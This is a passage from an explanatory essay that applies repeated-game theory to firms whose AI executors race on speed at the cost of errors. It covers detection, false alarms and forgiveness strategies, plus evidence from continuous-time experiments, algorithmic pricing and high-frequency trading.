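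Even a real shared danger may restrain nobody when there are many firms. Suppose fifty contractors each add 0.05 per cent a week to the chance of a ban, and the other figures stay the same. Each firm's own share of the danger costs it only about $1,000 a week, so acting fast still pays. Together they create a chance of about 2.5 per cent a week that all of them will lose their business. This costs each firm about $49,000 a week on average, and none of them gains a speed advantage because all are acting fast.

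## How quickly and accurately must cheating be detected for retaliation to sustain slowness?

Fifty contractors who each bear only a small part of a shared danger will not slow down because of it. But firms that compete for the same customers every week can restrain each other by threatening to retaliate, answering a rival's fast quotes with fast quotes of their own. Whether that threat works depends on how much the firms care about later weeks, and on how quickly and reliably each learns what the other has done.

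The prisoner's dilemma used earlier, with *w* = 4, *x* = 6, *a* = 100, *b* = 50 and *q* = 2 per cent, has payoffs in thousands of dollars a week. Each firm gets 0 if both deliberate and −3 if both act fast. If only one acts fast, it gets 2 and the other gets −7.

### A threat to race forever

Suppose both firms follow a grim trigger, so that one fast week by either starts a permanent race the week after. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff one week later is worth relative to the same payoff now. A firm that cheats gains 2 this week and loses 3 in every later week, and those later losses are worth 3δ/(1 − δ) today. The threat deters cheating if this is at least 2, which requires δ to be at least 0.4. In general the condition is

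δ ≥ (*w* − *qa*) / (*w* + *qb*)

The top is the weekly gain from cheating. The bottom is that gain plus the weekly loss when both firms race.

The harm to the rival, *b*, affects a firm's choice only when the firms meet repeatedly, because a firm that cheats provokes its rival into acting fast and then suffers from the rival's mistakes. Tripling *b* to 150 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.29, and setting *b* to zero raises it to 0.5.

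More accurate executors make the condition harder to meet. The threshold is 0.67 at an error rate of 1 per cent and 0.82 at 0.5 per cent. Greater accuracy raises the gain from cheating and makes the race that follows less harmful to firms, so they must be more patient for the threat of that race to deter them.

Repetition turns the weekly dilemma into an assurance game. With δ = 0.9, a firm's payoff over the whole future is 0 if both firms follow the grim trigger and −25 if it races from the start against a rival that follows it. Against a rival that always races, the firm gets −34 if it starts slow and −30 if it races at once, so racing forever is still an equilibrium. But a firm that starts slow loses only 4 if its rival always races and gains 25 if its rival follows the grim trigger, so Firm 1 should start slow if it sees at least a 14 per cent chance that Firm 2 will too.

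That chance depends partly on how patient Firm 2 is, which Firm 1 may not know. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (Maor, 2010) studies this problem. With full information, grim-trigger strategies form an equilibrium only if each player's discount factor is above its threshold, so one impatient firm is enough to start a race.

### Late detection and uncertain detection

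Suppose that Firm 1 learns of cheating only after Firm 2 has been fast for *L* weeks. Firm 2 then gains 2 a week for *L* weeks and loses 3 a week afterwards. Firm 2 does not benefit from cheating if 2(1 − δ^*L*) is at most 3δ^*L*, or equivalently if δ^*L* is at least 0.4. With δ = 0.9, δ^*L* is 0.43 after eight weeks and 0.39 after nine, so the longest detection lag that still deters cheating is eight weeks.

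A contractor that cheats loses its advantage as soon as its rival speeds up too. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model of a development race, the cheater keeps the lead it built in secret, so the same delay in detection does more harm.

Detection may also be random. Let *d* be the chance each week that Firm 1 discovers the cheating, in which case a permanent race starts the following week. A permanent race is worth −3/(1 − δ), or −30 when δ is 0.9. Cheating for one more week gains the cheater 2 but adds a chance *d* of losing 30 from next week, an expected loss of 27*d* in today's terms. The threat deters cheating if 27*d* is at least 2, so *d* must be at least about 7.4 per cent.

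At that rate, discovery takes 13.5 weeks on average, longer than the eight-week limit on a fixed lag. Random checks can be slower on average and still deter cheating because they sometimes detect it in the first week or two, when discounting has barely reduced the punishment.

A weekly discount factor of 0.9 implies very impatient firms, which value a dollar due in a year at less than half a cent. At 0.99, retaliation can sustain slowness with a detection lag of up to 91 weeks, or with a weekly detection chance as low as 0.7 per cent. The length of a period matters as much as patience, and executors that react in seconds can make periods very short.

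### What false alarms cost

Now let the evidence be wrong sometimes. Suppose both firms hear the same alarm, which starts a permanent race. It sounds with probability *d* in a week when one firm is cheating and with probability *f* in a week when neither is. Restraint is no longer worth 0, because an innocent pair will eventually set off the alarm. Its value *R* satisfies

*R* = δ[(1 − *f*)*R* − 30*f*]

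With δ = 0.9, *R* is −2.5 when *f* is 1 per cent and −14.2 when *f* is 10 per cent. Cheating for a week raises the chance of an alarm by *d* − *f*, and an alarm costs the firm the difference between *R* and −30. Deterrence therefore requires

2 ≤ δ(*d* − *f*)(*R* + 30)

Substituting *R* and solving for *d* shows that *d* must be at least 7.4 per cent plus 1.67 times *f*. Of the 1.67, 1 comes from the fact that an alarm that would have sounded anyway does not deter cheating. The other 0.67 arises because firms that expect to be punished unjustly have less to lose by cheating.

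| False-alarm rate per week | Detection chance needed | Average weekly loss under restraint | Chance of a year without a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.4% | 0 | 100% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 0.25 | 59% |
| 5% | 15.7% | 0.93 | 7% |
| 10% | 24.1% | 1.42 | 0.4% |

The average loss gives more weight to earlier weeks, as the firms do. At a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, it is almost half of the 3 a week that the firms would lose by racing from the beginning. If the threat deters all cheating, every race results from a false alarm and punishes two firms that did not cheat.

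Greater patience shrinks the 7.4 per cent but leaves the part that depends on false alarms unchanged. Under a permanent punishment, it also increases the average weekly loss, because patient firms care more about distant weeks, when the race will almost certainly have started. With *f* at 1 per cent, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 increases that loss from 0.25 to 1.49.

### Shorter races and better evidence

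One remedy is to make the punishment temporary. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members see the market price but not one another's output, so a low price may reflect either secret overproduction or weak demand. When the price falls below a trigger, all members raise output for a fixed number of periods and then return to the agreement. No member cheats in equilibrium, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. If members ignored low prices because they knew that nobody had cheated, cheating would become profitable.

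For the contractors, the threat of a one-week race is enough to deter cheating if detection is perfect, because the race lowers a firm's payoff by 2.7 in present value and cheating raises it by only 2. If the evidence is noisy, the race must be longer. Suppose a shared monitor sends test customers to the firms each week. Each test has a 50 per cent chance of raising an alarm if a firm is cheating and a 10 per cent chance if neither is. With two independent tests, the firms must decide whether to race when either test raises an alarm or only when both do.

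| Race starts when | Catches a cheat | False alarm | Shortest race that deters | Average weekly loss | Loss if the race is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two tests raises an alarm | 75% | 19% | 2 weeks | 0.74 | 1.89 |
| A single test raises an alarm | 50% | 10% | 3 weeks | 0.59 | 1.42 |
| Both of two tests raise an alarm | 25% | 1% | 4 weeks | 0.09 | 0.25 |

Demanding more evidence and punishing for longer results in by far the smallest loss here, even though it misses three out of four cheats each week. If the punishment hurts both firms equally, the average weekly loss is at least 2*f*/(*d* − *f*), no matter how long the race lasts or how patient the firms are. This minimum is 0.5 for the single test and 0.08 for the pair.

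Requiring too much evidence before retaliating can make deterrence fail. If each test caught a cheat only 25 per cent of the time, the threat of a permanent race after one positive test would be just enough to deter cheating. Requiring both tests to be positive would cut the chance of detection to 6.25 per cent, below the 9.1 per cent needed when *f* is 1 per cent.

Firms can also gather evidence over time. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players agree to choose at random in fixed proportions but see only the resulting choices. Contractors would be in this position if they promised to have a manager check a random half of all quotes. Seven unchecked quotes in a row would prove little, because an honest firm has a 1 in 128 chance of such a run from any given starting point and will eventually produce one.

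One of the paper's solutions is a test that updates after every observation. It limits the chance of ever punishing an innocent player and detects cheating that matters within a finite expected time. The other solution tests observations in batches of fixed size. It handles every kind of cheating and keeps the threats credible at every point, but it does not limit the chance of ever punishing an innocent player.

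A cleverer strategy cannot make up for very poor evidence. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved a limit that applies to every equilibrium when signals are noisy, whatever strategies the players use:

gain from cheating ≤ √( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × variance of payoffs )

Detectability measures how much cheating changes the probability of each signal. For a single alarm it is (*d* − *f*)²/(*f*(1 − *f*)). If *f* is 10 per cent and *d* falls from 50 to 30 per cent, detectability falls to a quarter of its previous value. Greater patience can make up for this weaker evidence, but with the same variance, keeping the same limit would require raising δ from 0.9 to about 0.97.

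This analysis assumes that both firms receive the same reports of cheating. If only Firm 1 receives a false report and speeds up in response, Firm 2 sees this as unprovoked cheating. A central monitor that reports to both firms avoids this confusion. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies this idea to firms that promise to share information about security problems, and finds that imperfect public assessments can still support cooperation if the firms are patient enough.

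### Forgiveness and graduated responses

Without a monitor, firms might copy each other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. One accident is then enough to set off repeated retaliation. If Firm 2's executor skips the manager for a week by mistake, Firm 1 is fast the next week while Firm 2 is slow again, and they keep alternating. Each loses 2.5 a week on average. Further accidents move them between this pattern, mutual speed and mutual restraint, and in the long run they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible outcomes. The average loss is then 2 a week, however rare the accidents are.

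Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three ways of coping with such errors:

- Generosity means letting some offences pass. If Firm 1 sees every fast week, it can overlook up to about 55 per cent of them at random and still deter cheating when δ is 0.9.
- Contrition means accepting retaliation for one's own mistake without hitting back. After its accident, Firm 2 stays slow for a week while Firm 1 is fast, and the feud ends.
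- Pavlov means changing one's choice whenever the last payoff was low. After the accident both firms are fast for a week and then both slow down. Against a firm that is always fast, however, Pavlov keeps returning to slow and loses 5 a week on average, compared with 3 for racing.

Using tournaments, simulations and theory, Wu and Axelrod found that generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players that had not adapted to noise, and that contrite tit-for-tat was even more effective against players that had adapted. Contrition relies on the offender knowing that it made a mistake. If Firm 1 retaliates because it wrongly believes that Firm 2 cheated, Firm 2 has no mistake to correct and may retaliate in turn.

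Contrition also avoids a problem with mutual punishment. Once a race has begun, both firms would gain by calling it off, and if each expects the other to agree to that, the threat of a race is not credible. When the offender alone stays slow, the injured firm gains 2 that week and has no reason to cancel the punishment. The offender loses 7 by accepting the punishment, but 9.3 if it refuses for a week and then has to accept anyway.

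In *Unbeatable cooperative strategies under noise*, Timmermans (2021) found that the strategies that do best under noise are generally the most forgiving, which also makes them easier to exploit. Raising the rewards for cooperation made it easier to find strategies that were both successful and hard to exploit.

A graduated response needs a penalty at its first step. Suppose the first alarm brings only a warning and the second starts a permanent race. With false alarms at 1 per cent and δ at 0.9, deterring a firm that has not yet been warned would take a detection chance of almost 99 per cent, because the firm risks little more than losing its clean record.

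Investigating the week that caused the alarm works better. Suppose an alarm from the single test in the table above triggers an audit that confirms 90 per cent of real offences and clears 95 per cent of innocent pairs. The detection chance becomes 45 per cent and the false-alarm rate 0.5 per cent. These rates leave a wide margin for sustaining restraint, though someone must pay for the audits and give the auditors access.

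### Endings, crowds and decisive wins

If both firms know which week will be their last, they will both cheat in it, because no punishment can follow. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the week before, so they will cheat then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week. An uncertain end avoids this because there is always some chance of another week, but it also makes the future count for less. If there is a 1 per cent chance each week that the firms stop competing, a δ of 0.9 is effectively 0.891, and the eight-week detection lag becomes too long. If a known last date is unavoidable, each firm could leave a deposit that it loses if caught cheating. With the single test, a deposit of $5,000 would remove the temptation in the final week, since cheating gains $2,000 but raises the chance of losing the deposit by 40 percentage points.

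False alarms are more frequent in larger groups. Suppose fifty contractors have the same individual payoffs and each has a 1 per cent chance a week of setting off a false alarm. If any alarm starts a permanent race among all of them, a false alarm will start one in about 39 per cent of weeks even when everybody is slow. The firms would lose 2.3 a week on average by trying to cooperate, not much better than racing, and a firm's own cheating would have to trigger an alarm 56 per cent of the time for retaliation to deter it.

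The problem gets worse when the only evidence is a total, such as the number of bad quotes in the whole city. Pai, Roth and Ullman (2014), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, showed that if no single player's conduct changes the signals much, then, for a fixed level of patience, every equilibrium is close to what the players would do if they met only once.

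Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, found that the information needed for cooperation grows roughly in proportion to the number of players. But collective punishments such as price wars require patience that grows exponentially with group size. Their alternative is to audit players at random and punish only the offenders. They cite as an example the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, which organizes more than 7,000 producers, monitors their sales, and can fine violators or seize their syrup.

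The contractors could do the same with fines. If a firm's alarm goes off in 25 per cent of the weeks when it cheats and 1 per cent of the weeks when it doesn't, a fine of about $8,300 is enough to deter cheating. An honest firm pays about $83 a week on average, and the money can go back to the group, whereas a race would waste it. But firms that share the fines have a motive to accuse innocent firms, so the auditor should not be a competitor.

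Finally, retaliation cannot work if cheating wins the whole contest before anyone can respond. The contractors rarely face this, but two countries racing to build AI might. In Gan's model of a pause in AI development, a country that advances in secret wins if its rival fails to discover this in time, and it cannot be punished later. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if its secret advance succeeds and 1 if discovery leads to an open race. Cheating therefore gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so the chance of discovery in time must be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent, to deter it.

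Those odds make cheating unprofitable, but a country that tried anyway, perhaps because it valued winning more than its rival supposed, would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan argues that a government which wants to limit that risk, as well as remove the temptation, needs more monitoring. Keeping the chance of success below 10 per cent would take monitoring about six times as intensive. His model leaves out false findings, which he says could make an agreement harder to sustain. He also says repeated renewals could make it easier to sustain by giving each side more future cooperation to lose.

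## Do faster reactions make mutual restraint easier or harder?

The contractors have so far been able to change speed only once a week. AI executors could respond to a rival's move within seconds, which would make restraint easier in one way and harder in another. A quick response leaves a cheating firm less time to profit before its rival retaliates. But a firm that responds quickly has also seen less evidence, so it is more likely to retaliate against a rival that did nothing wrong. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether each firm can see the other's choice directly.

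### When each side can see what the other does

Faster reactions make restraint easier in the prisoner's dilemma of the last section, because a firm that cheats gains $2,000 a week only until its rival responds. If the rival responds after a day, the firm gains about $290, and after an hour about $12. The threat of a permanent race deters cheating when a payoff one period later is worth at least 0.4 of the same payoff now, where a period is the time between chances to respond. If firms can respond only every four weeks, their weekly discount factor must be at least 0.80. If they can respond every week, 0.4 is enough, and if they can respond every day, 0.002 is.

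Quick replies can also offset the damage that more accurate executors do to restraint. At an error rate of 0.5 per cent, restraint requires a discount factor of 0.82 if firms respond weekly but only 0.26 if they respond daily.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, tested how reaction time affects cooperation among students at the University of California, Santa Cruz. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds and then changed partners. Some could switch between cooperating and cheating at any moment and saw their partner's current choice on the screen. Others could switch only after each of eight equal steps, and a third group chose once. The median pair cooperated 89 per cent of the time when they could switch freely, 25 per cent with eight steps, and never when they chose once.

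Payoffs affected cooperation much less when players could react quickly. With the largest temptation to cheat and the mildest punishment, the median cooperation rate was zero for pairs limited to eight steps, but 81 per cent for pairs that could switch freely. Further sessions varied the number of steps from two to 60. Cooperation never became established with two or four steps, but with 60 one-second steps it came close to the level in continuous play.

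These games had a known end, which in theory should have ruined cooperation from the start, as a known last week would for the contractors. But the players cooperated until the last few seconds. Friedman and Oprea's explanation is that a player who can react quickly loses little by planning to cooperate to the end and retaliate if necessary. If the contractors know the date of their last job, a firm that waits too long to cheat gives up the $2,000 a week it could have gained by cheating first, and loses $7,000 a week instead of $3,000 until it reacts. Compared with cheating at the best moment, it ends up $6,000 worse off if it takes a week to react and about $36 worse off if it takes an hour. Ending restraint a week too early costs $3,000, so with hourly reactions a firm has little reason to try to cheat first.

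*Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar experiment in Bologna with 240 participants, who could switch actions every 0.16 seconds. Players knew in advance when some games would end, while in others a random draw after each tick decided whether the game ended.

| Length of game | Known end: mean cooperation | Random end: mean cooperation |
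|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds (average, if random) | 65.5% | 66.9% |
| 20 seconds (average, if random) | 63.3% | 52.3% |

In games played in rounds, a random end usually supports more cooperation than a known one, for the reason given in the last section. Here, a random end made no difference to cooperation in long games and reduced it in short ones. Players of games in rounds also tend to cheat earlier as they gain experience, but in the 60-second games with a known end, they learned to cheat later. Cooperation finally broke down about 18 seconds before the end in the first six games and 7 seconds before the end in the last five.

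The researchers think players in the short random games were slower to learn that cooperation pays. Victims took about a second and a half to retaliate, and some of those games ended before they could, which made cheating the better choice in those cases. Fast reactions therefore help only if the rivals will keep meeting for much longer than it takes to react. Contractors who compete for years and can react in a day easily meet that condition.

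None of the players in either experiment was an AI system, and all of them could see exactly what the other side was doing.

### When the evidence is noisy

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares three changes: making partners more patient, letting them change their choices more often, and giving them reports sooner. All three have the same effect if partners can see each other's choices. If the reports are noisy, only patience reliably helps, and the other two changes make cooperation harder when the partners are already patient. Contractors are usually in the noisy case, because they have to guess whether a rival's manager still reads the quotes.

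Suppose a shared monitor passes on homeowners' complaints about bad quotes without naming the firm. Complaints arrive once every ten weeks on average if both managers are checking, and once every two weeks if one firm is cheating. Both firms race for a while after a complaint. Even if they can see complaints and change speed immediately, the shortest race that deters cheating lowers each firm's payoff by an average of 0.5 a week, because complaints sometimes arrive when nobody has cheated.

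The firms would make far fewer mistakes if they raced only after two complaints in the same week. But that rule fails if they see complaints as they arrive, because a firm that had seen none by Friday could cheat over the weekend with less than a 1 per cent chance of drawing two complaints. If the monitor holds back its reports until Sunday night, the rule works because neither firm knows during the week whether it is safe to cheat.

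Now suppose the monitor reports good conduct. It posts a notice whenever it sees a manager correct a quote, again without naming the firm, and each working manager prompts one notice a week on average. A firm that stops checking produces no notices, so silence is the sign of cheating. In any given hour, silence is almost certain whether or not anybody is cheating, so firms that punished an hour's silence would be racing nearly all the time. A whole week of silence is some evidence of cheating.

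The table shows each firm's average weekly loss from mistaken races, for a weekly discount factor of 0.96. With complaints, the firms race after a single complaint in the first row and after two complaints in a week in the other rows. With notices, they race after a week without a notice. In a permanent race, each firm loses 3 a week.

| What the firms can do | Monitor reports complaints | Monitor reports good conduct |
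|---|---|---|
| See reports at once and change speed at once | 0.5 | Restraint fails |
| See reports weekly and change speed at any time | 0.26 | 2.0 |
| See reports weekly and change speed weekly | 0.11 | 1.2 |

The middle row is worse than the bottom one because a firm that can change speed at any time might cheat for a single day. This hardly raises the chance of two complaints, so the race that follows them has to be longer to deter it. A longer race is a stronger deterrent only if firms are patient. At a discount factor of 0.9, even a permanent race would not deter cheating in the middle row.

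This is an argument for inspectors who look for failures and report them in batches. Certifying only good conduct can help firms maintain restraint if they react over a month, but not if they react within an hour.

Evidence may also come as a constantly fluctuating figure, such as a market price. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, studied two firms that try to keep prices up by limiting output. Neither firm can see the other's output, only the price, which depends on their total output and on noise. If the firms can react quickly enough, they cannot sustain any collusion, even if they can pay each other compensation. This remains true when a glance at the price would show whether they were colluding.

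The trouble is that a short interval contains much more noise than information. Suppose that cheating shifts the week's figure by one standard deviation, roughly the size of its ordinary ups and downs. Over a day the shift is a seventh as large, but the ups and downs shrink only by a factor of 2.6. If firms set an alarm that noise alone will trip 1 per cent of the time, it behaves as follows:

| Firms react to | Chance that the alarm catches a cheat | Least average weekly loss from mistaken races |
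|---|---|---|
| A week's figure | 9.2% | 0.24 |
| A day's figure | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| An hour's figure | 1.2% | About 9 |

With an interval of an hour, trying to cooperate leaves the players worse off than racing. Waiting too long is also bad because a cheat can profit throughout the wait, so the best interval is somewhere in between. Sannikov and Skrzypacz point to a cartel of producers of lysine, an amino acid, that first tried to enforce a target price. Members quarrelled about who had caused the price to fall, and the attempt failed. They then had their trade association collect each company's sales every month, and a company that sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. The sales figures came more slowly, but they showed which company had sold too much.

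According to *Continuous Time Limits*, the impossibility result can change abruptly if a player's conduct has even a small effect on the signal's variability as well as its average. A contractor that stops checking might well make complaints more erratic as well as more numerous, so the result may not apply to the contractors.

Laboratory evidence that a middle interval works best is weak. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2012) had 96 students play a game of this kind in pairs, with output fixed for one, two or three periods at a time. They chose the payoffs so that collusion was an equilibrium only when output was fixed for two periods. Overall, the students cooperated in 25, 25 and 21 per cent of choices, and the differences were not significant. Over seven matches, cooperation declined among the students who could react fastest and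 those who had to wait longest, but not in the middle group. By the last two matches the middle group cooperated most, but its lead over the fastest group was still not significant. The students seem to have understood the advantage of a quick reply immediately, but the drawback of acting on thin evidence only after several games, if at all.

### Restraint that harms customers

Rivals can see each other's online prices almost perfectly. Friedman and Oprea mention a computerized system that, in the 1990s, let US airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. The US Department of Justice concluded that the system helped the airlines keep fares high, costing passengers up to $2 billion.

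Airlines had to respond to one another, but retailers can use software to respond automatically. In a letter to the British competition authority, MacKay and Brown described five large American online retailers, some of which updated prices weekly, some daily and some within the hour. The faster firms reacted to price changes by the slower ones and charged substantially less. In the economists' model, the slow firm expects the fast one to answer a price cut before many customers have switched. It gains little from cutting its price, so it keeps the price up. The fast firm can then charge more too while still being cheaper, even though its lower price looks like fierce competition. The retailers' prices fit this account, but estimating what they would have charged without the software requires a model.

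The two firms in this model have made no agreement and are not punishing anyone, so MacKay and Weinstein treat the higher prices as a distinct kind of harm in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022). In WTOP's *What's 'algorithmic coercion,' and why is it making things we buy more expensive?* (2026), MacKay says that airlines and hotels have used pricing algorithms for years, and that one of the big changes is watching rivals' prices and reacting in real time.

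Homeowners benefit if both contractors check their quotes, but lose if both stop undercutting each other. A monitor that shows each contractor the other's quotes and when they were sent would make both kinds of restraint easier. A safer monitor would publish the times but not the prices.

### What an executor can react to

An AI executor can respond in milliseconds, but only to what it can observe. Firm 1 can send a test request to learn how long Firm 2 takes to answer. But it will learn only gradually, from complaints and lost money, whether Firm 2's manager reads the quotes.

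This suggests that the firms should promise each other a delay rather than a check. If both agree to send no quote within an hour of the request, a quote that arrives after ten seconds is clear evidence of cheating, and Firm 1's executor can safely drop its own delay in response. Firm 2 could still wait out the hour without checking the quote, but this would win it no jobs, and at an error rate of 2 per cent it would lose $2,000 a week to its own mistakes. It would keep the manager unless the manager's time cost more than that. Once speed no longer wins jobs, each firm's interest in avoiding its own mistakes replaces much of the inspection that would otherwise be needed.

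An executor should not be allowed to start a race over a single complaint. A person could review complaints once a month instead, though the right interval depends on how much evidence arrives. An executor that sends a thousand quotes a day may provide as much evidence about its error rate in a day as a human estimator would in a year, provided that someone finds and counts its errors. A firm that competes against such an executor could therefore review the evidence more often without making more mistakes.

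### Programs that rivals can read

Software might also remove the need to wait for evidence of cheating, if each firm can read the other's program before either acts. Moshe Tennenholtz called the resulting arrangement a program equilibrium in a 2004 paper of that name. In the simplest version, each firm submits a program with the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, deliberate; otherwise act fast". When both submit it, both deliberate and each gets 0. A firm that submits anything else faces a rival that acts fast, and gets −3 at best. Restraint is therefore an equilibrium even if the firms meet only once, so patience and detection lags no longer matter.

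Brookings's *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms* explains that a retailer that encodes its pricing rule in software commits itself to that rule in the short run. Rivals cannot read the code, however, so they have to infer the rule from the prices.

The rule about identical programs is fragile, because two firms that wrote the same promise in slightly different code would race each other. It also does not rule out a race, because if Firm 2 submits a program that always acts fast, Firm 1 can do no better than to submit one too. Each firm also has to know that the program it read is the one its rival is running. Firm 2 could show Firm 1 a careful program and run a different one, or run the careful one alongside a second executor under another company's name.

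Modern executors are even harder to read. A neural network's code does not spell out its behaviour in a form that a rival could check line by line, so Firm 1 could read all of Firm 2's executor and still not know what it would do. A short program that holds each quote for an hour is much easier to read, and a trusted third party could run it for both firms, but nobody can tell from the program whether the manager uses the hour.

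## What has been observed in real and experimental speed races?

Economists have measured one speed race in detail, between trading programs on stock exchanges. These programs place and cancel orders without asking a person, so they are executors in the sense used here, though many follow much simpler rules than a modern AI system. They compete on decision speed, which traders measured in thousandths of a second around 2011 and in millionths or even billionths by 2021.

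### Why old prices create a prize

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) explain why trading programs race to reach an exchange first. An exchange keeps a list of offers to buy and sell, and handles incoming messages one at a time, in order of arrival. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £10.01 when news arrives that makes the share worth £10.11. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while every other fast firm does what traders call sniping, which is trying to buy the share before the offer is cancelled. Even if all the firms see the news at the same instant and own the same equipment, the exchange still handles one message before the others. If a sniper's message comes first, the sniper makes 10p.

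Some invented figures show how this becomes a race. Suppose investors trade 100 shares an hour, paying 1p more than a share is worth when they buy and receiving 1p less when they sell. News moves the share's value by 11p ten times an hour. The firm that posts the offers earns 100p an hour from investors. Sniping its outdated offers gains 10p each time, the 11p move less the 1p margin, which also comes to 100p an hour. The two amounts are equal because firms can choose between posting and sniping. If the margin were above 1p, posting would be more profitable, and firms would undercut one another until the two were equal again. If it were below 1p, no firm would post.

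With *N* equally fast firms, one posts offers and the others try to snipe them. The poster loses the race (*N* − 1)/*N* of the time, so it keeps 100/*N* pence an hour, and each sniper makes the same. Two firms therefore get 50p an hour each. Suppose a faster connection costs 30p an hour. If only one firm has it, that firm gets the whole 100p, because it can post offers and always cancel them in time. Its slow rival gets nothing, whether it posts or snipes. The table shows Firm 1's earnings in pence an hour.

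| Firm 1's choice | Firm 2 keeps its old connection | Firm 2 buys a faster one |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old connection | 50 | 0 |
| Buy a faster one | 70 | 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, and an earlier draft of *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* calls it one. Investors pay 1p a share whether or not the firms upgrade. If more firms can enter, a third can still cover the 30p cost of its equipment, so 90p of the 100p that investors pay each hour goes on equipment.

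The prize doesn't shrink as the firms get faster, because it depends on how far and how often news moves the price. The winner gets the same 10p whether it is ahead by a thousandth or a millionth of a second. Budish, Cramton and Shim found the same pattern in market data: competition had raised the speed a firm needed to catch the opportunities, but had not made them smaller or rarer. The contractors' game has only two speeds, so the race ends once both firms are fast. But a trading firm that has caught up with its rival can fall behind again next year and face the same choice.

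The trading model has no counterpart to *q*, the extra error rate of acting fast. The firms' upgrades waste money but cause no errors. The model is therefore good evidence that a small head start can keep rivals racing, but it is no evidence about how many mistakes they will accept to win.

### How long the races last and what they cost

Ordinary market data show only successful orders, so researchers can see who won a race but not whether anyone else competed. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full record of messages, which includes failed attempts to buy or cancel. According to the NBER's summary of the work, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample covered 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days in autumn 2015.

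They found about 537 races per company per day, or about one a minute, for shares in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the loser's but was processed first because of small random delays in the exchange's computers. Races accounted for about 22 per cent of trading volume.

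The average prize in a race was only about £2, and the 90th percentile was about £7. In a fifth of races, the winner had lost money one second later. But the prizes add up, and Aquilina and colleagues estimate that sniping acts like a tax of about 0.0053 per cent on trading outside races. Investors pay just over 0.03 per cent to trade, so ending the races would cut that cost by about 17 per cent. Extrapolating to stock markets worldwide gives total prizes of about $5 billion a year. This is the estimate that depends most on assumptions, because the data cover only one exchange in one autumn.

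The study measures the prizes, not what firms spent to win them. In the model with free entry, the two are nearly equal. In London, though, six firms won 82 per cent of the races, and a group that small might keep part of the money as profit. Those six also did about 80 per cent of the sniping but posted only 42 per cent of the offers that traders accepted in races. Much of the race therefore consists of fast firms taking money from slower ones, whereas in the simple model equally fast firms take turns doing so.

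Speed has also done investors some good. Aquilina and colleagues note that electronic trading is cheaper than trading on floors was, and that most of the fall in cost came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. So the early gains in speed, when programs replaced people, seem to have been worthwhile, and the later gains of a few millionths of a second much less so. The same could be true for contractors, since a quote within the hour may really help a homeowner with a leaking roof, but getting it in two seconds instead of four only decides who gets the job.

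An AI executor built on a large language model is much too slow for this race. Races between such executors would last seconds or minutes, which leaves time for some checks, though probably not for human review. The exchange's rule carries over better. If customers take the first acceptable quote, as the AI shopping assistants described at the beginning mostly did, two contractors with identical executors still compete for a prize that goes to whoever is slightly ahead.

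### Why an exchange doesn't slow the race down

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose ending the race by having the exchange collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all in an auction at one price. A firm with an outdated offer usually has time to cancel it before the auction, and firms that still want to trade against outdated offers must compete on price. An advantage of 10 millionths of a second then matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens one time in 10,000.

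Yet when Budish, Lee and Shim (2019) circulated *Will the Market Fix the Market?*, all 13 US stock exchanges still handled orders one at a time. The published version, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024), explains why. Exchanges compete so hard on trading fees that they make little from them, and they profit instead by selling speed, such as faster connections and data. Switching to auctions would remove their customers' reason to buy these.

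An exchange that adopted a new design and could no longer sell speed might hope to make up the loss by attracting investors from other exchanges, since its trading would be cheaper. But if the others copied the design, competition would push fees back down, and none of them would have speed to sell. The old design can therefore survive in equilibrium even though it wastes money.

Several exchanges have proposed a less drastic change: "speed bumps", which are short delays meant to protect posted offers. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from five trading venues between 2015 and 2019, and say that regulators have not broadly agreed on what to do.

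This matters for AI executors because a rule that applies to everyone avoids the dilemma. If a marketplace held all quotes for an hour, neither contractor would have to trust the other. But a marketplace that sold priority access to contractors' executors would lose income from the delay, just as an exchange would. A marketplace whose income depends on satisfied customers would have more reason to slow the race, so the lesson from exchanges applies only where the rule-maker profits from the race.

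### Looking for less time when a rival may get there first

Trading shows that firms will pay for speed. Psychologists have used games to study whether people also check less carefully when they have a rival. In Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues' *Rivals in the dark* (2014), players choose between options with unknown payoffs. They can sample each option before choosing, but a rival may take the better one while they are still looking. Players cut their sampling to almost the minimum. Simulations showed that they were right to, because a rival would often take the better option from a player who kept looking.

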